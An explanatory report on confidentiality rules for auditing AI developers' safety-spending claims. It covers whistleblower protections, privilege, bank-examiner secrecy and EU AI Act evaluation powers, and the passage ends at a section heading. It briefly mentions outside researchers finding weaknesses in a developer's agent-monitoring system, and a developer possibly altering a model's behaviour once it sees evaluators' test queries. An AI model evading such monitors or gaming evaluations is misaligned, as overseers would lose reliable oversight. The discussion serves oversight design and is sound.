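The Defend Trade Secrets Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, including individual contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves the notice out of a person's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. The immunity refers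 to trade secret law and not to claims for breach of contract, so the NDA should contain its own exception for these reports.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, is broader in one respect. It bars anyone from impeding an individual's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle SEC charges over agreements it had asked clients to sign. An agreement that requires an auditor to warn the developer before contacting the SEC can also break the rule. In 2016 the SEC penalised BlueLinx, a building products company, over severance agreements that required departing employees to notify its legal department before making certain disclosures.

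State laws on AI add protection for a smaller group. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. A knowingly false claim about safety spending might count as a violation, because the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act probably doesn't protect the auditor's staff, because they don't work for the developer. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does protect people who work for a company's contractors.

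OpenAI's contract excerpts allow disclosures required by law or a court order, provided the recipient tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntary reports, although the full contracts may. An audit agreement should state plainly that nothing in it prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation to a government agency, and that anyone who does so need not tell the developer.

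Much of what an auditor might find would be misleading but not illegal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). A developer might break no law by quoting only the favourable half of an audit report in a blog post. The agreement should therefore let the auditor correct any public misstatement of its conclusion.

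### Papers covered by legal privilege

Developers have a good reason to withhold some documents even from an auditor they trust. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. If the invented developer's lawyer had written a memo on whether the 20% claim could mislead investors, shareholders who later sued could not ordinarily obtain it. Showing the memo to an outside auditor would usually waive the privilege, and the shareholders could then demand it. The agreement can state that disclosure does not waive the privilege, but that clause binds only the parties who signed it, so a court need not apply it against the shareholders.

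US law protects papers prepared for litigation, known as work product, more generously. In *United States v. Deloitte* (D.C. Circuit, 2010), the government wanted papers that Dow Chemical, its opponent in a tax dispute, had shown to Deloitte, Dow's financial auditor. The court held that Dow had not waived work-product protection, because Deloitte was not a potential adversary and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the papers confidential, given accountants' professional duty of confidence. The court also held that a memo written by Deloitte could contain protected work product if it recorded the thinking of Dow's lawyers, and it sent the memo back to the lower court for closer review.

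An AI evaluator has no such professional duty, so a developer would have to rely on the NDA. The *Deloitte* court accepted that a confidentiality agreement could support a reasonable expectation of secrecy, but only if it was strong and not too heavily qualified. Each right to publish that makes the audit more useful could therefore make the agreement look weaker to a court. The parties can reduce this risk by keeping privileged papers outside the publication clause, and preferably outside the audit. By contrast, Congress has allowed banks to give privileged papers to their supervisors without waiving privilege towards anyone else.

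The auditor rarely needs to see the developer's legal advice to test a spending claim. Privilege protects what a client and lawyer say to each other, not the underlying facts, so the payroll and job logs remain available. A developer could abuse privilege by copying a lawyer into every message about the safety budget. To guard against this, the developer should list each document it withholds, with its author, date and general subject, and a lawyer who doesn't work for the developer could check a sample. If the withheld documents are the only evidence of why a large project took place, the auditor should leave that project's hours unverified.

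### Written permission for employees

An NDA between the developer and the auditor doesn't release employees from their own duties of confidence. An engineer who explains a project code to the auditor may be breaking an employment contract, even though the developer invited the auditor in. Employees need written permission specifying what they may discuss, with whom and through which channels. Disagreement between the two sides over such limits led to a dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

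OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The Information, a technology news site, had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September, and OpenAI had opened an investigation into the leak. On 1 October, OpenAI said in a statement that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). It later said they had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a note, its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the employees had disclosed (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach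 of trust’*). They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers reject this account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property, and told the Wall Street Journal that he had authorisation to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. Wang said OpenAI's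 stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. In a joint letter, the three said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and were not the source for The Information's story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

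Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. Part of the dispute concerned Korbak's use of Signal, a private messaging app, alongside OpenAI's Slack to communicate with Greenblatt. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited disappearing messages against them. Korbak said these were a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Written permission would have shown which channels Korbak could use and what Balesni could send, but it would not have settled the complaint about Wang's access to an inbox or whatever other breach OpenAI had in mind.

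Uncertainty about the rules can affect an audit even if the company acted fairly. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. The letter, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic allows employees to talk to METR but excludes certain categories of information, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak.

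For a spending audit, the permission could fit on one page. It would name the auditors, the months they will be on site, an approved messaging channel, and someone who must answer questions about the limits within a day. It would list subjects that staff may discuss freely, such as who worked on a project, for how long and why, and subjects that need approval, such as unreleased model designs. Staff should be free to volunteer information as well as answer questions, and to speak without a manager in the room. The developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a good-faith conversation within these limits. The auditor should promise not to tell the developer who said what, unless the employee agrees or the law requires it.

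## How bank examiners keep what they see confidential

A nondisclosure agreement protects only what the developer and the auditor can agree on, and either of them can withdraw. US law gives bank examiners a right to read a bank's records whether or not the bank agrees, and it also controls what happens to whatever they read or write. According to Infobae, Anthropic likened its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public, a comparison that is only partly right.

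Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers most other state-chartered banks. Each has its own confidentiality rules, but all three treat examination reports as their own property.

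### Access in exchange for secrecy

Under 12 U.S.C. 481, examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, without the bank's consent. A bank can't keep its payroll off limits or withhold a loan file because it is commercially sensitive.

In return, what the examiner obtains or writes becomes confidential supervisory information. This is non-public information that a bank supervisor creates or obtains in supervising a bank, and the supervisor controls its release. The Federal Reserve defines the term in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), at 12 CFR 261.2 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The definition covers non-public information that is exempt from public-records requests under the banking exemption, including anything "created or obtained in furtherance of the Board's supervisory, investigatory, or enforcement activities"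 (the Board is the Federal Reserve's governing body), and any information derived from or related to that material. Examples include examination reports, supervisors' letters and requests for documents in an investigation.

The information remains the Board's property even when it is in the bank's files. Unless an exception applies, the bank may not disclose it, including its own examination report, without written permission from the Board's general counsel. This holds even if the report is favorable. Outsiders who ask for the information must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

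Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013) warned small banks not to disclose their ratings without permission to potential buyers or to insurers deciding whether to cover the banks' directors. It suggested pointing them to public documents instead, such as the financial reports that banks file every quarter.

A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from quoting only the favourable parts of an audit report. It would also stop the developer from publishing the whole report, so the audit would leave readers no better informed.

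### Records a bank made for itself

The definition of confidential supervisory information excludes documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and still holds, unless they contain such information. Without this exception, the definition could cover a bank's payroll file as soon as an examiner asked for it. The examiner's copy is still confidential supervisory information, but the bank can go on using its own copy as before and can show it to outsiders if privacy law allows.

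In a proposed rule, the OCC (2026) uses a business plan as an example. The plan on the bank's computers is the bank's own, but a copy that the bank sends to the OCC for supervision is confidential when the OCC holds it. The exception for the bank's own documents would not cover a document that the bank prepared in response to supervision or one that contains a supervisor's feedback.

Under rules like these, the hypothetical developer's payroll, project and compute records would still belong to it, and it could still publish its headcount. The coded extract would probably be confidential supervisory information, because the developer would have prepared it only for the examination. A line in the board's minutes recording that the examiner doubted the 20% claim would probably be confidential supervisory information too, because the Federal Reserve's definition includes any part of a document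 that would reveal protected information.

Some records are harder to classify. Suppose an examiner criticised a developer's record-keeping, and the developer then started a monthly report on safety computing that didn't mention the criticism. When the Federal Reserve (2020) last revised its rules, a commenter asked it to clarify the status of such "business as usual" documents. It declined, leaving banks and their supervisors to decide case by case.

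The exception lets a bank publish its own figures but not the supervisor's opinion of them. The same rule would not suit a spending audit, because the developer has already published its figure and readers lack an independent opinion of it.

### Lawyers, auditors and contractors

People at a bank have to read an examiner's criticism to respond to it. Under 12 CFR 261.21, a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve may share confidential supervisory information with its own and its affiliates' directors, officers and employees when necessary or appropriate for business purposes. It may also share the information with outside lawyers and auditors when necessary or appropriate for their legal or auditing work.

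Before the Federal Reserve's revised rule took effect in October 2020, lawyers and auditors had to read the material on the bank's premises and could not copy it or take it away, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Federal Reserve dropped that restriction. It had also proposed that lawyers and auditors sign specific agreements about handling the material, but commenters objected that professional duties already required both groups to keep it confidential, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

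The rules are stricter for consultants and other contractors. A bank no longer needs approval before sharing information with them, but each contractor must need the information for its work and must promise in writing to protect it and use it for nothing else. The bank must also keep a log detailed enough to identify what it disclosed, and give the log to the Federal Reserve on request.

An AI evaluator without a professional code is in a similar position to these contractors. A spending audit could use both the written promise and the log. If the developer recorded each file it showed the auditor, both sides could later check whether a leaked document had been part of the audit. The log would be sensitive too, since a list of project files reveals something about the projects.

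The Federal Reserve sometimes examines the same subject at several banks at once, and some banks wanted to compare the feedback they received. The Fed refused to let them, partly because competitors could misuse the information and partly because advice written for one bank may be wrong for another. If an auditor examined several AI developers, competitors could misuse that feedback too.

### Public-records requests, lawsuits and privilege

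Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. An exemption for bank supervision, 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(8), lets agencies withhold material contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports on financial institutions, and courts have read it broadly. An agency that examined AI developers could not use this exemption for their records and would have to rely on the Act's other exemptions or on a new law.

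The supervisor also controls access in lawsuits. A shareholder who sues a bank and wants to use its examination report must apply to the Federal Reserve, explain why the information isn't available elsewhere, and promise to obtain a court order protecting the report. A bank that receives a subpoena for the report must tell the Federal Reserve and refuse to hand it over. It must keep refusing even if a court orders disclosure, unless the order comes from a federal court that gave the Federal Reserve a chance to oppose disclosure. A private evaluator under subpoena has no comparable rule to rely on. Its contract may require it to warn the developer, but it must eventually obey a valid order.

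A separate law, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), protects the bank's legal advice. A bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor doesn't waive the privilege towards anyone else. The Federal Reserve advises banks to mark privileged papers clearly. Supervisors have their own privilege, the bank examination privilege, which protects candid communication between examiners and banks and which the bank cannot waive.

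No such law protects a developer that shares its lawyers' advice with a private evaluator. Anthropic doesn't let its staff share information protected by attorney-client privilege with METR, probably because sharing it could waive the privilege. Bank examiners can therefore see privileged documents that METR can't. This matters more for incidents than for spending, because a lawyer may have led the internal investigation of an incident and written the fullest account of it.

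### Penalties for leaks

According to Gibson Dunn, federal examination reports carry a warning that cites 18 U.S.C. 641, a law against stealing government property. Violations can be felonies. Regulators have also imposed large fines and barred firms from some consulting work for years.

In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York then working at Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague, Jason Gross. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and accepted a three-year limit on certain consulting work. It paid the Federal Reserve a further $36.3 million in 2016.

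The threat of criminal prosecution has since weakened. In 2020 the Federal Reserve defended it, while noting that accidental disclosures would not be crimes. It cited several cases, including *United States v. Blaszczak*, about a leak of a health agency's plans for payment rates. In 2022 the appeals court that had decided that case reconsidered it and held that the agency's confidential plans were not property or a "thing of value" under the law. An examination report differs from a plan for payment rates, so the ruling does not settle whether leaking a report is a crime.

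A private evaluator who stole a developer's compute logs for a rival could also be prosecuted, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. But if the evaluator revealed too much at a conference, the developer would probably have only the remedies in its contract. A bank regulator could fine a careless bank without proving that anyone lost money.

### The OCC's proposal of August 2026

The OCC has concluded that its own confidentiality rules are too strict. In August 2026 it published a proposed rule and invited comments until 5 October. The OCC says the current rules make it difficult for banks to share information for legitimate reasons and for the public to hold the OCC accountable.

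The proposal would let banks share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, where this is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The recipients would be:

- affiliates of the bank;
- service providers incorporated in the United States that need the information for their work;
- a candidate for a senior executive job, one at a time, with the board's approval;
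- up to three possible partners in a merger or similar deal;
- those partners' US-based lawyers and consultants;
- nonprofits that combine anonymised information from several banks.

Everyone except the affiliates would need to be covered by a confidentiality agreement, in most cases one that the OCC could enforce in court. Usually, only the parties who signed a private NDA can enforce it.

The OCC would also remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules. It believes the threat of prosecution deters banks from lawful disclosure, and notes that recent court decisions have put that threat in doubt and that prosecution is a matter for the Justice Department. It could still refer a case to prosecutors, but would expect to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. If someone requested a record at least 25 years old, the OCC would no longer withhold it as confidential without good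 cause, such as personal details in the file. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have moved on and the criticisms no longer apply.

These changes would mostly help a bank's business partners. A depositor would still have no right to see last year's examination report. Twenty-five years would also be far too long for an audit of AI spending, since readers want to know what share goes to safety while the developer is still making claims about it. The developer's compute logs probably lose most of their value to a rival within a few years.

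The provision for nonprofits is the most relevant to AI. Under it, a university or research group could collect confidential information from several banks and publish the combined results. An auditor might similarly publish an average safety share for all frontier developers, which would reveal less than separate figures. But because there are so few developers, the average could still reveal one developer's share to the others. If four developers took part and the average was 12%, three with shares of 10%, 14% and 15% could pool their figures and work out that the fourth had 9%.

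### Silicon Valley Bank

Critics of supervisory secrecy argue that it keeps people from learning that a bank holding their money is weak, and keeps the public from learning that supervisors are doing a poor job. A recent example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The public learned only after the failure that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and that the Federal Reserve had rated its governance and controls deficient in August 2022. In a review published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities or acted forcefully enough on those they found. It also published the letters that supervisors had sent to the bank.

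An attentive investor could have seen the danger in the bank's public accounts. They showed that at the end of 2022 the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, while its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. But investors couldn't see that supervisors had spent months finding problems without getting them fixed, so the case is better evidence that secrecy protects supervisors from criticism than that it hides a bank's condition. The bank couldn't disclose the supervisors' findings on its own judgment that investors needed to know. During the 2020 revision, a commenter had asked the Federal Reserve to let banks disclose supervisory information when they determined that securities law required it. The Federal Reserve did not adopt the idea, preferring a common approach across the banking agencies.

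Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied the confidential ratings of US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They found that a benchmark based on earlier ratings, observable financial characteristics and market data explained 70–80% of the variation. The public could predict less than this, because the earlier ratings are secret too. Ratings differed more from the benchmark when examiners had greater access to private information, which suggests that examiners' opinions are most informative when outsiders are least able to guess them. The study also found that some examiners were persistently stricter than others, which a bank's customers can't allow for if they see neither the rating nor the examiner's name.

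Supervisors reply that examinations work only if both sides can speak frankly. The OCC wants more disclosure but warns that uncontrolled release could drive away customers and investors and even start a run. Examiners might then soften their criticism, and banks might hesitate to share information that would look bad in public. The Federal Reserve likewise rejected a suggestion to protect only information that the public would misunderstand. It said there was no objective way to identify such information and that the suggestion conflicted with the need for candour.

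The danger of a run is a strong argument for secrecy at banks. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once, so publishing the 31 findings in 2022 might have hastened the failure. AI developers have no depositors. If an auditor found a safety share of 9% instead of 20%, the developer might lose customers and its share price might fall, but it wouldn't face a run.

The need for candour applies more directly to AI. An engineer who expects to see their words in a report may not admit that a "safety" project was really product work. This is a good reason to keep interview notes and draft findings confidential, but a weaker reason to hide the conclusion, especially when most of the evidence comes from payroll and job logs, which don't depend on staff being candid.

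### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

The law gives bank examiners access to a bank, but an embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission. Anthropic chose to give METR's staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement when the contract allows. An examiner who writes a harsh report can return the next year even if the bank objects. An evaluator can't be sure of being allowed back, which may make it more cautious even if nobody at the developer ever complains.

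A bank supervisor can act on a finding without making it public, by ordering the bank to raise more capital, change its management or stop a risky business. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so if the company ignores its advice, METR's main recourse is to tell the public. Secrecy therefore weakens a private evaluator much more than it weakens a supervisor, and a spending auditor would be in METR's position.

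METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, a freedom that bank examiners lack. It used this freedom to publish reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A bank examiner who found similar flaws in a bank's fraud controls would describe them in a confidential letter. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews, does need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

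Staffing is another difference. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the bank comparison "works against" Anthropic. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, whereas METR's six-person team would spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Krell offered no figures, but Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each member of METR's team, which gives his argument some support.

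Krell had broad risk reviews in mind, and a spending audit is narrower. If the invented developer's auditor spent half a day tracing each of 100 entries for staff, projects and computing jobs back to the original records, two people could finish in about five weeks. Deciding whether the largest projects were really safety work would take longer and require more expertise, but not a permanent team of dozens. Having no legal right to the records would probably hinder the auditor more than having a small staff.

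### Examination results that the public can read

Evaluations under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 are a closer precedent for a spending audit than the work of resident examiners. Regulators assess how well a bank meets the credit needs of its local communities, including poorer neighbourhoods, and since 1990 they have had to publish part of each evaluation.

The Act divides the evaluation into a public section and a confidential one. The public section gives the bank's rating, the regulator's conclusions, and the facts and data that support them. The confidential section contains anything that identifies customers, employees or people who provided information in confidence, along with statements the regulator considers too sensitive or speculative to release. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the public sections among the documents the Federal Reserve makes available online.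 Its definition of confidential supervisory information excludes documents that the Act requires regulators to publish.

A law on AI spending could use the same division. The public section would contain the developer's claim, the auditor's figure for the safety share and the rule for counting shared projects. The confidential section would hold the staff codes, project descriptions and computing totals. Congress could also copy 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), so that developers could show legal advice to the auditor without losing privilege.

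Publication wouldn't guarantee a demanding audit. Nearly every bank receives one of the top two of four Community Reinvestment Act ratings, and critics have long complained that the ratings are too high. But because the ratings and the reasons for them are public, critics can make that argument about individual banks.

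## Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, powers over AI developers that partly resemble those of a bank examiner. The Commission can demand information from a frontier developer without its consent, and the officials who receive it must keep it confidential. The Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based in California. But lawmakers wrote it to control the risks of AI products, not to check how companies spend their money, and this limits what the Commission can ask for.

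### What Article 78 protects

Article 78, the Act's main confidentiality rule, binds the Commission, the national authorities that monitor products on sale, and notified bodies (organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems). According to SpringLex's online copy of the provision, *Article 78 Confidentiality*, it also binds "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation".

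Everyone bound by Article 78 must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows that the article specifically mentions source code. The article also protects national security, legal proceedings, classified information and the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. An official who leaked a developer's code would therefore breach the article, and so would one who told the developer which records the Commission planned to check.

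"Confidential business information" could mean almost anything a company prefers not to publish. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, warn that developers could exploit the phrase, and argue that it should cover only information that meets the legal test for a trade secret. On that reading, a headcount would not be protected merely because it was embarrassing.

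Article 78(2), which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, allows authorities to request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Authorities must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete any data they no longer need for the original purpose. They could keep data for years, because the Commission generally has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and longer if it takes certain investigative steps.

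Two other provisions apply these protections to general-purpose models. Article 53(7) covers information that authorities obtain under the Act's basic duties for such models, and Article 55(3) covers information obtained under the duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Both refer to information "including trade secrets", which implies that developers will hand over trade secrets. The provisions restrict what the authorities may do with them.

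Article 78 doesn't stop EU authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The Commission may also share confidential information, which could include a developer's records, with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

### When someone may reveal a trade secret

Article 78 makes an exception to its protection of trade secrets for the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. In these cases, a court must reject a company's claim against a person who revealed its secret:

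- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the press;
- to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if the person acted to protect the general public interest;
- as a worker, to workers' representatives who needed the information to do their job;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

Suppose a Commission official learned that the invented developer's safety share was 9% rather than the advertised 20%. If executives had knowingly lied to investors, telling the public might count as exposing wrongdoing. But if they had made an honest mistake about which projects to count, the disclosure would be harder to fit into any of the four cases. The official would be taking a risk either way. The directive provides a defence against trade secret claims, but it is unclear how much it would help an official whose employer brought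 disciplinary proceedings.

### Information requests and model evaluations

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's lawyers may send the answer, but the developer remains responsible for it.

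*Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, or by other means, including source code.

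The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. The procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force eight days later. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used the powers, because neither article requires it to announce a request or an evaluation. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

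### Payroll, budgets and compute allocation

Neither article mentions payroll, project budgets or the allocation of computing resources. The Commission could obtain such records under Article 91 only if they were part of the required documentation or necessary to assess compliance.

*Article 53* requires developers to keep technical documentation containing at least the items in Annex XI of the Act, including the computing used to train the model, the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission could therefore learn that the invented developer's latest model took, say, 10 million accelerator-hours to train. That figure would not show how the developer used the other 90 million hours of its research compute, or how many of them went to safety.

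To ask for more, the Commission would have to connect the information to a duty in the Act, but the Act doesn't require developers to spend any particular share of their resources on safety. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Knowing whether a developer's safety share was 9% or 20% wouldn't establish whether it had met these duties.

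The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the Commission a better argument. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. To check that promise, the Commission could reasonably ask how many people worked on a particular model's risks and what budget they had, but it would have little reason to ask for anyone's salary.

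Even then, the Commission would probably get only half of what it needed to check the 20% claim. It could ask how many hours the risk teams used, but to calculate a share it would also need the total, which includes many projects unrelated to compliance. The developer could object that this total is not strictly necessary, and could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research and development on AI models before they reach the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this exclusion. The Commission could reply that it can't judge whether a team's resources are appropriate without knowing the company's size. But the code measures resources against the risks of the models, so that reply might justify asking for a rough total but hardly a year of job logs.

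An evaluation under Article 92 is even less suited to a spending audit, because the AI Office evaluates a model rather than the developer's payroll. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal safeguards and procedures. Staffing could come up in that dialogue, but the only fines mentioned in Article 92 are for failing to provide access.

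If the developer's 20% figure for safety spending were false and it repeated that figure in response to a request under Article 91, the Commission could still fine it for supplying misleading information. The developer might therefore be more careful in a letter to the Commission than in a blog post.

### Employee-level access and the logging rule

Under Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation, the Commission's access to a model may include its source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

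This resembles METR's access at Anthropic, except that Anthropic chose to grant it and excluded subjects such as model architectures. A developer that refused the Commission access could be fined. But the regulation refers to access to the model, and that access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Even if an engineer's login also opened planning documents and staff lists, the Commission could not use Article 2(2) to search them for evidence about the safety budget.

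Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This rule protects the evaluation from the developer, whereas most confidentiality rules protect the developer from its examiners. If the developer could read the Commission's test questions as they arrived, it could work out which weakness the Commission suspected and change the model's behaviour before the test ended. It could also prepare excuses for the results before officially seeing them.

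A spending auditor has a similar problem. An access log might show that the auditor opened the files of six people on project P-117, and managers could then coach those six before their interviews. A complete ban on logging would be reckless, though, because security staff use logs to notice when someone has stolen a password or copied thousands of files. The parties to a private audit could instead have an outside law firm keep the log and let the developer see it only if there is evidence of a leak or after the auditor has finished testing.

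### The Commission's outside experts

The outside experts whom the Commission appoints must meet stricter conditions than most private evaluators. Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it would count against an evaluator that had recently worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI, even though that experience might make it the best qualified.

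Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's information security. The expert must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential under Article 78 and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. The limit to strictly necessary data and the duty to delete it also apply to experts. A developer may object in writing if it believes an expert lacks the required skill or independence, but the Commission makes the final decision. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

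Experts must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. It binds EU officials to professional secrecy even after they leave their posts, and specifically mentions information about companies' "cost components". An expert who obtained a developer's safety budget would therefore have to keep it confidential under both the treaty and the AI Act. This duty applies even without a contract with the developer, and the developer could not use a contract to widen it.

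### Letting outside advisers read the file

A developer accused of breaking the Act needs to see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may be another company's secrets. Under Article 8 of the implementing regulation, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can request the documents mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. The same article normally lets a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts advising the developer read the whole file unredacted, under terms the Commission sets.

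These advisers represent the accused developer but may not be its employees, and they are not auditors. They may not tell the developer, or anyone else who hasn't signed the terms, what the documents contain. They may use the documents only in that case or related proceedings. If an adviser takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it ends, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the restricted documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's value to the defence.

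A spending audit could borrow this arrangement for disputes about evidence. Suppose three engineers told the auditor that P-117 was really a product project, and the developer challenged the finding. Giving the interview notes to managers would expose the engineers. Under an agreed procedure, the developer's outside lawyer could read the notes, check whether they supported the finding and argue the point with the auditor, without telling the managers who had said what. But the auditor would need the engineers' agreement if it had promised not to reveal their names to anyone.

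### Making developers justify their secrets

Companies have an incentive to mark everything confidential, since doing so takes almost no effort. Article 9 of the implementing regulation makes such claims more work: the Commission can require a company to identify each passage it considers secret and justify the claim for every document or part of a document. The company may also have to provide a redacted version with a short description of each passage it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

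If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company what it intends to reveal. The company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision setting the date after which it will disclose the information. That date must be at least a week after it notifies the company.

If the Commission held the hypothetical note from a manager about a safety team's shortfall in computing, the developer would have to give separate reasons for hiding the shortfall and the unreleased model's name. Fear of bad publicity would not be enough.

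Article 9 covers only formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. A developer that answers an ordinary request under Article 91 doesn't have to justify every confidential marking in this way. Members of the public can also request Commission documents under a separate EU law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

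### *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*

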